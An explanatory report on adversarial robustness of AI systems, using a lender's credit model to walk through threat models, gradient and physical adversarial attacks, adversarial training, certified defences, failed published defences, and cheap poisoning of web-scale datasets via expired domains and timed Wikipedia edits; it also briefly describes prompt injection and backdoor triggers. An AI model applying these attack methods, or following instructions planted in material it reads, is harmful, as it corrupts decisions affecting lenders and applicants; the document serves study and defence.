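# Securing AI Systems Against Human Adversaries: Robustness as a Part of Trustworthy AI

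## What robustness means and its place in trustworthy AI

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an artificial-intelligence (AI) system to keep working as intended while somebody tries to disrupt it. The attacker may be a fraudster, a business rival, or a researcher looking for weaknesses before a fraudster finds them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions several well-known failures of image-recognition software: altered images made it mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, misidentify people wearing glasses, and steer cars into oncoming lanes. The field that studies such attacks, also called adversarial machine learning, produced more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, according to the taxonomy.

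Since 2019, the European Union's expert group on AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and NIST have each listed properties that make an AI system trustworthy. All three lists include robustness, along with fairness, privacy and transparency. The term does not mean the same thing in all three, which matters to anyone who has to check whether a system is robust.

### A lender's credit model

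When a lender uses conventional software to decide who gets a loan, a programmer writes the rule, for example "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half of their income". Machine learning software instead has components, called models, that find patterns in data without a human having programmed the rules (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023).

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The lender's model takes in facts about an applicant (income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments) and returns an estimate p, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender picks a cut-off, say 0.2, and refuses any applicant whose p is above it.

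The parameters come from training. The lender starts with records of past borrowers, each labeled "repaid" or "defaulted", and chooses a loss, which is a formula for how wrong an estimate was. A common choice is −ln(1 − p) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(p) for one who defaulted. If a borrower repaid, an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The training program adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the records. In deployment, the lender then runs the model on new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Each application sent to the finished model is a query. The reply may be only a yes or no, or it may include the estimate itself, from which an outsider can learn much more.

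Making software this way gives an attacker two openings that a hand-written rule does not. The rule is derived from the records, so anyone who can change the records can change the rule. The lender's evidence that the rule works also covers only applications like those in the records, so anyone who can choose unusual inputs may find some on which it fails. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs, unlike many methods in modern cryptography, which mathematicians can prove secure under stated conditions. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and those defences may fail against a new attack.

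### Adversaries and threat models

An adversary is a person or group who deliberately tries to make an AI system fail, leak information or serve their own purposes. The term applies whatever their motives, so it covers researchers as well as fraudsters. A threat model is a statement of what the adversary wants, what they can change or access, and what they know about the system.

A lender's claim that its credit model is robust means little unless the lender says against whom, because the same model can hold up well under one threat model and badly under another. An applicant who expects a refusal wants a loan, can change any detail the lender does not check, and knows little about the model except that a steady income helps. A rival firm wants the scoring formula and can send thousands of invented applications through the website. A dishonest clerk at the company that supplies the repayment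 records can alter the training data, perhaps without ever seeing the model. Limiting the number of applications from each address would hinder the rival but not the clerk.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the adversary's goal, capabilities and knowledge. These five dimensions amount to a threat model plus a description of the target. They leave out ordinary cybersecurity attacks that would work on any computer, such as stealing a loan officer's password.

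They divide AI systems by type into predictive and generative. The credit model is predictive because it returns a label or a number. Generative systems produce text, images or other content, and the lender may well have one too, such as a customer-service chatbot built on a large language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce more text). The difference affects security because a language model receives its developer's instructions and other people's data through the same channel, as text, so the data can contain instructions, unlike a column of income figures.

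An attack's stage is either training or deployment. The taxonomy classifies the attacker's goal using three properties from computer security. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can obtain information. The lender loses confidentiality when an outsider learns that a named person once borrowed there. Integrity, in this setting, means that the system performs its intended task. It fails when an adversary gets the model to approve an applicant who is unlikely to repay. Availability means timely and reliable access for people entitled to use the service. An adversary can attack availability by submitting inputs that take unusually long to process, which delays honest applicants.

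Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", as is usual in the field, and use it for both secrets about the model and information about the people in the training data. The distinction matters because different parties are harmed. For example, a stolen scoring formula hurts the lender, while a leaked loan record hurts the borrower. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth adversarial goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may be used for.

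Capability refers to what the adversary controls. This may be the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment, or only the ability to send queries. With generative systems, it can also be the documents and web pages that a model reads while it works. The table classifies the main attacks under this scheme, with the lender as the target.

| Attack | In the lender's case | Stage | Goal | What the adversary needs |
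|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An applicant alters details on purpose so that the model gets the application wrong | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input |
| Poisoning | Someone plants false repayment records, and the trained model misbehaves | Training | Integrity or availability | Control of some training data, or of the model |
| Backdoor | Planted records lead the model to approve any application that contains a chosen trigger | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Usually control of both training data and input |
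| Membership inference | An outsider works out from the model's answers whether a person's record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Model extraction | A rival copies the model's behaviour or parameters from its answers | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Jailbreak | A customer gets the chatbot to do what its developer forbade | Deployment | Misuse | Queries |
| Prompt injection | Instructions in an applicant's letter redirect the language model that summarises it for a loan officer | Deployment | Integrity, privacy or availability | Control of material the model reads |

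The remaining dimension is knowledge, which is separate from control, since a person may know every parameter of a model and be unable to change any of them. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and its architecture (the form of the function whose parameters are set during training). Someone with a copy of the credit model can calculate how far each change to an application would move the estimate without sending the lender a single query. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows almost nothing about the system's internals and can only send inputs and observe the outputs, as any applicant can. In a gray-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

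Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because they use interfaces that are already open to everyone. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. Such tests can matter even to a lender that guards its model closely. Secrets leak, employees change jobs, and some developers publish their models' parameters, so a defence that depends on the adversary's ignorance may not last. The adversary may also learn how the defence works and design an attack specifically against it, which is called an adaptive attack. A defence that has been tested only against older, off-the-shelf attacks has not been seriously tested.

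### Forged applications and recessions

Suppose a loan applicant uploads a forged payslip that doubles her income. The model uses the false figure to predict a low probability of default, and the lender pays out. Now suppose every applicant is honest, but the lender trained its model on data from ten years of low unemployment and a recession begins. Five years in the same job is now weaker evidence that an applicant will repay, because the employer may be about to close. The model underestimates the risk here too. Researchers call this second problem a distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on.

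Withstanding the forged payslip takes adversarial robustness, while withstanding the recession takes non-adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working under noise, faults and changed conditions that nobody intended. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti et al., 2022) reviewed 380 papers and found robustness "ill-defined" across them, with these two as its main branches (it calls the non-adversarial one "natural" robustness). As an example of natural robustness failing, it cites Tesla's driving software mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. Its adversarial example is stickers on the ground that fooled Tesla's Autopilot. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) draws a similar line between inherent risks, such as errors and implementation flaws, and adversarial risks, which come from deliberate action.

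Non-adversarial and adversarial robustness require different measurements, even though failures of either lead to bad loans that look alike in the accounts. Let f be the model, x an application, y its true outcome and ℓ the loss. To measure non-adversarial robustness, the lender averages ℓ(f(x), y) over applications from the changed conditions. To measure adversarial robustness, it replaces each x with x′, the altered version that makes the loss largest among those the threat model allows, and averages the resulting losses.

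The two figures can be far apart. Suppose honest mistakes make reported incomes wrong by up to 5 per cent in either direction. Most of these errors change nothing, because most applicants are nowhere near the cut-off. Of the few who cross it, some wrongly gain a loan and others wrongly lose one. But if applicants know the cut-off and misstate their incomes by up to the same 5 per cent, everyone just short of it moves across, all in the same direction. Testing the model with random errors would not have warned the lender of this.

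In the case of the forged payslip, the model arguably did nothing wrong, since it gave a reasonable answer about a person with twice the income. The weak point was that the lender trusted the document. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Trustworthy AI* that in many practical situations adversaries can change only what a system observes, not the numbers inside it. For example, wearing patterned glasses to evade a face-verification system is easy, but editing the image in the computer's memory is hard. A lender can therefore give applicants one less thing to alter, without changing the model, by taking incomes from tax records. This makes adversarial robustness a property of the whole system, including the checks and the staff around the model.

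### Robustness in the lists of trustworthy-AI properties

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. According to PANELFIT, a set of guidelines that connects these requirements to data-protection law, "technical robustness and safety" has four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Resistance to adversaries is thus one of four parts of a single requirement. The group also uses "robust" more broadly, as one of three overall qualities alongside "lawful" and "ethical". In this sense,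 robustness covers the system's social environment as well as its technology.

A month later, forty-two countries adopted a set of OECD principles on artificial intelligence, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reported. The fourth of the five principles is "robustness, security and safety". The current text of the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* asks that systems function appropriately under normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, "or other adverse conditions", which covers both forged payslips and recessions.

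NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides trustworthiness differently, into seven characteristics: validity and reliability, which come first; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The chapter that explains them, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), places robustness under "valid and reliable" and defines it, following an international standard, as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". It places adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data under "secure and resilient". The two categories overlap, since NIST adds that resilience "relates to robustness" and extends to adversarial use. The EU AI Act's *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate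 to the risks* also treats attacks as a matter of cybersecurity.

Yet in the 2025 taxonomy, also a NIST publication, Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, as researchers in their field usually do, so NIST publications use the word in two senses. A lender could test its credit model on data from past recessions and report that it is robust in the sense of the 2023 framework, without learning whether the model withstands forged payslips. A buyer or regulator reading such a report should look for the threat model and, if there is none, assume that the claim concerns non-adversarial robustness at most.

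NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes on the framework's page. None of these is a security topic, so the passage on fairness, which begins with "concerns for equality and equity" in the 2023 version, looks more likely to change than the passage on security.

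The 2023 version also lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among those that NIST considers undesirable. A lender could easily end up with one, because security protects it from applicants who cheat, as with the forged payslip, but applicants also need protection from the lender's model. The model can wrong an applicant by, for example, refusing her because of a mistake in her file or because people from her neighbourhood defaulted in the past. She is then a decision subject, a person about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision. Her protection depends mainly on the other characteristics, such as fairness and transparency. Li and colleagues describe how the two sides want different things even from an explanation of the same credit model. Bank executives hope to find its defects, while applicants want to know why it rejected them and what they could do to qualify. The same applicant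 can both forge a payslip and be treated unfairly by the model.

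## Altered inputs: how adversarial examples work and how models are defended against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. A model receives an image as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each primary colour at each pixel, and an adversary can change all of them a little without anyone noticing. Changes to a loan application are more likely to be noticed, because it contains perhaps twenty numbers and a loan officer may read every one.

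Researchers first limit how much the adversary may change an input. The usual limit, ε (epsilon), is the most that any one number in the input may change. The field's standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent of the range. The adversary searches for the change δ (delta) within this limit that makes the loss ℓ(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, where f is the model, x the original image and y its correct label. If the loss gets large enough, the model returns the wrong class. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when the adversary may alter each one within the limit.

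Nobody can try every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and even if each could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2 to the power of 3,072 combinations. The adversary needs a way to tell which changes are worth making.

### Gradient attacks

The gradient of the loss gives that information. It is a list with one entry for each number in the image, and each entry shows how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. Training programs compute the same kind of list for the model's parameters to lower the loss. Anyone who has the model can instead compute the list for the image, which takes little computing power, and use it to raise the loss.

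Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method. It raises a number by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. When each pixel could change by at most 0.25 (ε = 0.25), one neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. People could still read the altered digits easily.

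A single step works well if the loss rises in a straight line, but in a deep network the loss often curves, so the gradient at the original image becomes inaccurate as the image changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling any pixel value that had moved further than ε back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). On a CIFAR-10 model that they had trained to resist attacks, accuracy fell from 87.3 per cent on unaltered images to 56.1 per cent after the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent after seven small steps and 45.8 per cent after twenty.

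Failing to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. To see how much their search might be missing, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which is plausible for the networks they tested but unproven.

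### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness with a linear model, the simplest kind, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The adversary changes each input by 0.02, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, so together they add 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. If the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, raising the score from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 27 to 73 per cent, which reverses the model's answer.

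Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the adversary achieved with changes of the same size. If the score starts at −1, this changes the probability by less than half a percentage point.

If a model has n inputs with weights of size m, changing each input by ε moves the score by εmn in the worst case and by about εm√n if the changes are random. The worst-case effect is therefore about √n times larger, which is 100 times for 10,000 inputs but only about 4.5 times for twenty. This is one reason image models are much more vulnerable to tiny changes than a credit model with a short application form, where an applicant has to misstate something substantial.

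It also explains why training on random noise does little to prepare a network for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network without noise and found that its error rate on attacked digits was 89.4 per cent. Adding random noise to the training digits barely changed that rate, which was 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another. Training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

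For a linear model, the one-step attack finds the worst possible change exactly. One linear model misclassified 1.6 per cent of handwritten 3s and 7s without the attack and 99 per cent with it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly to make training easier. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation at the time.

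Later measurements count against this argument. A common kind of deep network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the argument assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this and found that they lie on different pieces. The path from the image to its adversarial version crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The sum of many small effects is probably still part of the explanation, but it explains linear models much better than deep ones.

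### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which a lender or a car maker may keep secret. Secrecy gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer: an image altered to fool one model frequently fools others, including models with a different architecture or different training data. An adversary can train a substitute model on similar data, use its parameters to create adversarial examples, and send them to the target.

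Transferred attacks are less effective against models trained to resist them. Mądry and colleagues tested their hardened CIFAR-10 model with seven-step attacks. Its accuracy was 50.0 per cent when they attacked it directly, 64.2 per cent on images prepared on an independently trained copy of the same hardened network, and 86.0 per cent on images prepared on a copy with ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3 per cent. A developer who tests only with images prepared on an ordinary model may therefore greatly overestimate how well their own model resists attack.

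The other route uses the target's own replies. If a system returns a probability, the adversary can change one input value slightly, measure how the probability changes, and repeat this for the other values to estimate the gradient. Other methods skip the gradient, try random changes and keep those that help. If the system returns only yes or no, the adversary usually needs more queries. Limiting the number of queries slows these attacks but doesn't protect against an image prepared on a substitute model.

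### Stickers and eyeglass frames

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues mention misread stop signs and misidentified people wearing glasses. These examples come from experiments that tested whether an adversary who cannot directly edit an image's pixel values could still fool a model by altering objects in front of the camera.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed coloured patterns and fixed them to eyeglass frames to fool face-recognition networks. They had complete knowledge of the networks and used gradients to choose the colours. Because a physical pattern must work under more varied conditions than a digital one, they required each pattern to work across several photographs of the wearer, blend neighbouring colours smoothly, and be printable on an ordinary printer. Three of the researchers then wore the frames indoors. They avoided recognition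 in 80 to 100 per cent of the images, depending on the wearer and the network. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, with success rates from about 16 to 100 per cent.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They computed the arrangement to fool a classifier from many distances and angles. The classifier, which they had trained on American road signs, classified the stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in every image from the stationary tests and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames taken from a moving car.

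These results are old and concern small classifiers that the attackers knew in full. The stop-sign classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car's software must first find the sign and can compare many frames, a map and other sensors. Still, the experiments showed that an attack can work after it is printed and photographed from different viewpoints. They also revealed a gap in the usual threat model. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than ε allows, but a person still sees a stop sign. High robust accuracy at an ε of 8 is therefore no evidence that a model resists stickers.

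### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far is to attack the model while training it. Instead of the average loss on the original images, adversarial training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small after an adversary has done the worst to each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of images, the training program first runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Each adjustment changes the model slightly, so the next batch needs new attacks. Mądry and colleagues justify this procedure with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. It implies that adjusting the parameters to lower the loss at the worst change to each image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks,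 and the attack finds the worst change only approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

The choice of attack used in training makes a large difference. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack at a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes it produces but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. A boundary between classes that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

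Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every adjustment to the model requires an attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. The large network used by Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, about eight points more than with adversarial training.

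The robustness gained in return has held up well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests hardened image models with a common set of attacks, lists the 2017 CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy as 44.04 per cent, less than two points below the 45.8 per cent its developers originally reported. Few defences from that period lost so little of their reported robustness under later attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

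Adversarial training provides no proof that a better attack will fail, while certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee. The best known certified defence is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The defender takes an image, makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and lets the model classify them all. The smoothed model's answer is the class with the most votes. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change to the image whose length is less than

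R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it gives about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered one. If the alteration is small compared with σ, the two sets consist largely of the same images, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, a change of length r reduces the winner's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). That share reaches one half, where the winner could lose, when r equals R. The proof does not depend on how the adversary searches, so the guarantee holds against any attack that changes the image by less than R.

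More noise raises σ, which lengthens the radius, but it also hides more of the picture, which lowers p and shortens the radius. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49 per cent of test images against changes of length up to 0.5.

The guarantee means only that the answer will not change, even if that answer is wrong. The defender also has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify a radius with 99.9 per cent confidence, which is far more computation than would be practical for each decision in most applications.

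Above all, the guarantee applies only to changes of limited length. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution contains 150,528 numbers. If the adversary spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over them, each moves by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the certified radius. Adding a sticker or slightly rotating the picture exceeds the radius by far more.

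Other certified defences involve a similar trade-off. One network on RobustBench has been proven to classify at least 32.24 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whatever an adversary does within the limit. The leaderboard's attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64 per cent, so the proven figure is nearly exact. But the network classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that certified defences are often slow to run or do worse under actual attack than models with adversarial training.

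### How published defences failed

Many defences proposed between these methods seemed to work at first but later failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all meant to withstand an adversary with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially. The remaining two were forms of adversarial training.

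Rounding is a simple way to obfuscate a gradient. A defence can round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model receives it. A very small change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the loss stays flat, the gradient is zero, and a gradient attack fails because it has no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist, though, and an adversary who knows about the rounding can find them with an adaptive attack that leaves the rounding out when computing the gradient and puts it back when checking the result. If a defence uses random choices, the adaptive attack averages the gradient over many of them.

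Developers responded by including adaptive attacks in their papers, but these evaluations still missed weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from major conferences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented all of them. Often the original attack had targeted only one component of the defence, or was so complicated that it failed for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength. No standard method worked on all thirteen, so testers had to work out what each defence depended on and target that, preferably with a simple attack. The same pattern has since reappeared in defences for language models.

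Testers now look for signs that an evaluation is unreliable, such as a single-step attack outperforming one with many steps, or an attack without full knowledge of the model outperforming one with it. Accuracy should also fall towards zero as ε grows. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. If a defence appears to withstand changes that large, the attack used to test it is broken.

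RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every model to make test results comparable. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation procedure while classifying because, as Huang and colleagues explain, adaptive attacks often break such defences and testing them reliably takes more care and money. Randomised smoothing is therefore excluded, even though it comes with a proof of robustness.

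A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses, so the leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Three entries, each an addition to a model that had already undergone adversarial training, show how this figure can differ from accuracy under the fixed set.

| Addition | Robust accuracy of the original model | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the strongest known attack |
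|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a record model from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE, on a model from 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, and an attack that works around this step removes the apparent gain. The stronger attack on the Neural ODE model included images altered to fool the original model, which also fooled the Neural ODE model. Under the stronger attacks, models with any of the three additions measure as less robust than the originals. Part of that shortfall may arise because the original models may not have been attacked as inventively, but the additions no longer show an improvement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 hardened models with ordinary ones, still gives a flattering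 figure of 75.28 per cent for a MeanSparse model, which it names as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

Defences based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have had similar problems. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports 56 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for a classifier built on a diffusion model's internal signals. Huang and colleagues attacked this kind of classifier with a method that averages over its randomness, and found that its robust accuracy dropped substantially. They report that purification, in which a diffusion model cleans an image before it reaches the classifier, is also vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

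Such attacks have so far required expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write attacks that break published image defences. It describes this task as hard even for expert researchers, though easier than breaking traditional security systems. If language models become good at it, developers will be able to use them to test a defence properly before publishing it, and adversaries will be able to use them to attack it.

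### The best robust accuracy, and what people achieve

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 is 73.71 per cent, achieved by a model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. That model classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary model on the same leaderboard classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. Robust accuracy has improved considerably since 2017, when it was 44 per cent, but progress has slowed. The record was about 66 per cent in 2020 and 71 per cent in 2023, and it has not risen since 2024.

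CIFAR-10 is also an easy test. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes rather than ten, the best model on RobustBench reaches 42.66 per cent accuracy under attack and 75.22 per cent without one. Researchers usually halve ε to 4 for ImageNet, but the thirty hardened models that Bunzel analysed still average only 46.69 per cent under attack.

Much of the recent gain in robustness came from more training data. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines late in training while the loss on the training images keeps falling. More images help, and diffusion models can produce them in any quantity. The record model trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10's training set. Huang and colleagues use diffusion models in another way, training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal signals,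 and report consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

How far can this go? Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted a formula to the results. With N parameters and D training images of a given quality, the loss is approximately

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The last one does not, and it puts a ceiling of about 90 per cent on robust accuracy, however much computing power the developer has. Coming close to the ceiling would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record model used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth of that. Extrapolating this far is speculative, and a better training method would change the constants, but nobody is going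 to reach 90 per cent by simply enlarging the present one.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) is more encouraging about scale, finding that each tenfold increase in a model's parameters lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. But it tested easier attacks, namely random noise, masks, inserted objects and image corruptions, none of which uses the model's gradient to search for the worst change. The result is therefore closer to what the field calls non-adversarial robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that, for models that process both images and text, extra computation at the time of answering improves resistance to attacks mainly if the models have already had adversarial training.

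To compare people with the predicted ceiling of 90 per cent, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under attack. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy was 90.46 per cent, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. Three colleagues are a very small sample. The comparison also favours people, because the attack was aimed at the model and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person.

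The attack caused some of the human errors. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the object in their label. In 39 per cent of these, the alteration led most people to the same wrong answer as the model, for example by making a horse look like another animal. An ε of 8 is therefore sometimes enough to change what a picture shows, although it is too small to add a sticker. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent, a gap of about 17 points.

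## Corrupted training data and models

The dishonest clerk at the lender's data supplier could poison the credit model by adding a few hundred invented borrowers to the repayment records. The lender would train the model on the fake records along with the real ones, and the damage would last until it retrained the model without the fake ones.

### Getting material into the training set

The clerk has inside access, but an outsider can also poison a model whose developer collects data from the web. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the adversary could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways an outsider could do so.

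The first uses expired domain names. LAION-400M lists the captions and web addresses of about 400 million pictures, which each user has to download. By then some website owners have let their domain names lapse, and anyone can buy the names and put different pictures at the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. They served no pictures, but in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained their own model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model put one chosen picture into the class they wanted.

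The second way is to time an edit to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia took twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. A false statement added just before its article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer deletes it soon afterwards. From 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an adversary could have got malicious edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia to block anyone who tried this on a large scale. They also looked for signs of past expired-domain attacks and found none.

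A developer can also get a corrupted model from a supplier. The lender would probably download a language model that another organisation had trained and adapt it for its chatbot. That organisation may have deliberately tampered with the model, or may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

### What training does with false records

Training lowers the average loss over all records, true and false. A false record's effect on the model depends largely on whether true records contradict it.

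Suppose the clerk wants to make the credit model worse for everyone and swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" on random records. Thousands of honest records from similar borrowers point the other way, so the clerk must corrupt a sizeable share of the file to do much harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of general damage in language models. They trained models on text of which a share ε was corrupt and compared how well they predicted clean text with matched models trained on clean text alone. The loss of quality was roughly C·ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both drifted with the model's size and the length of training. General damage thus depends on the share of bad data. (Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, who taught it to post abuse in 2016, supplied a great deal of it.)

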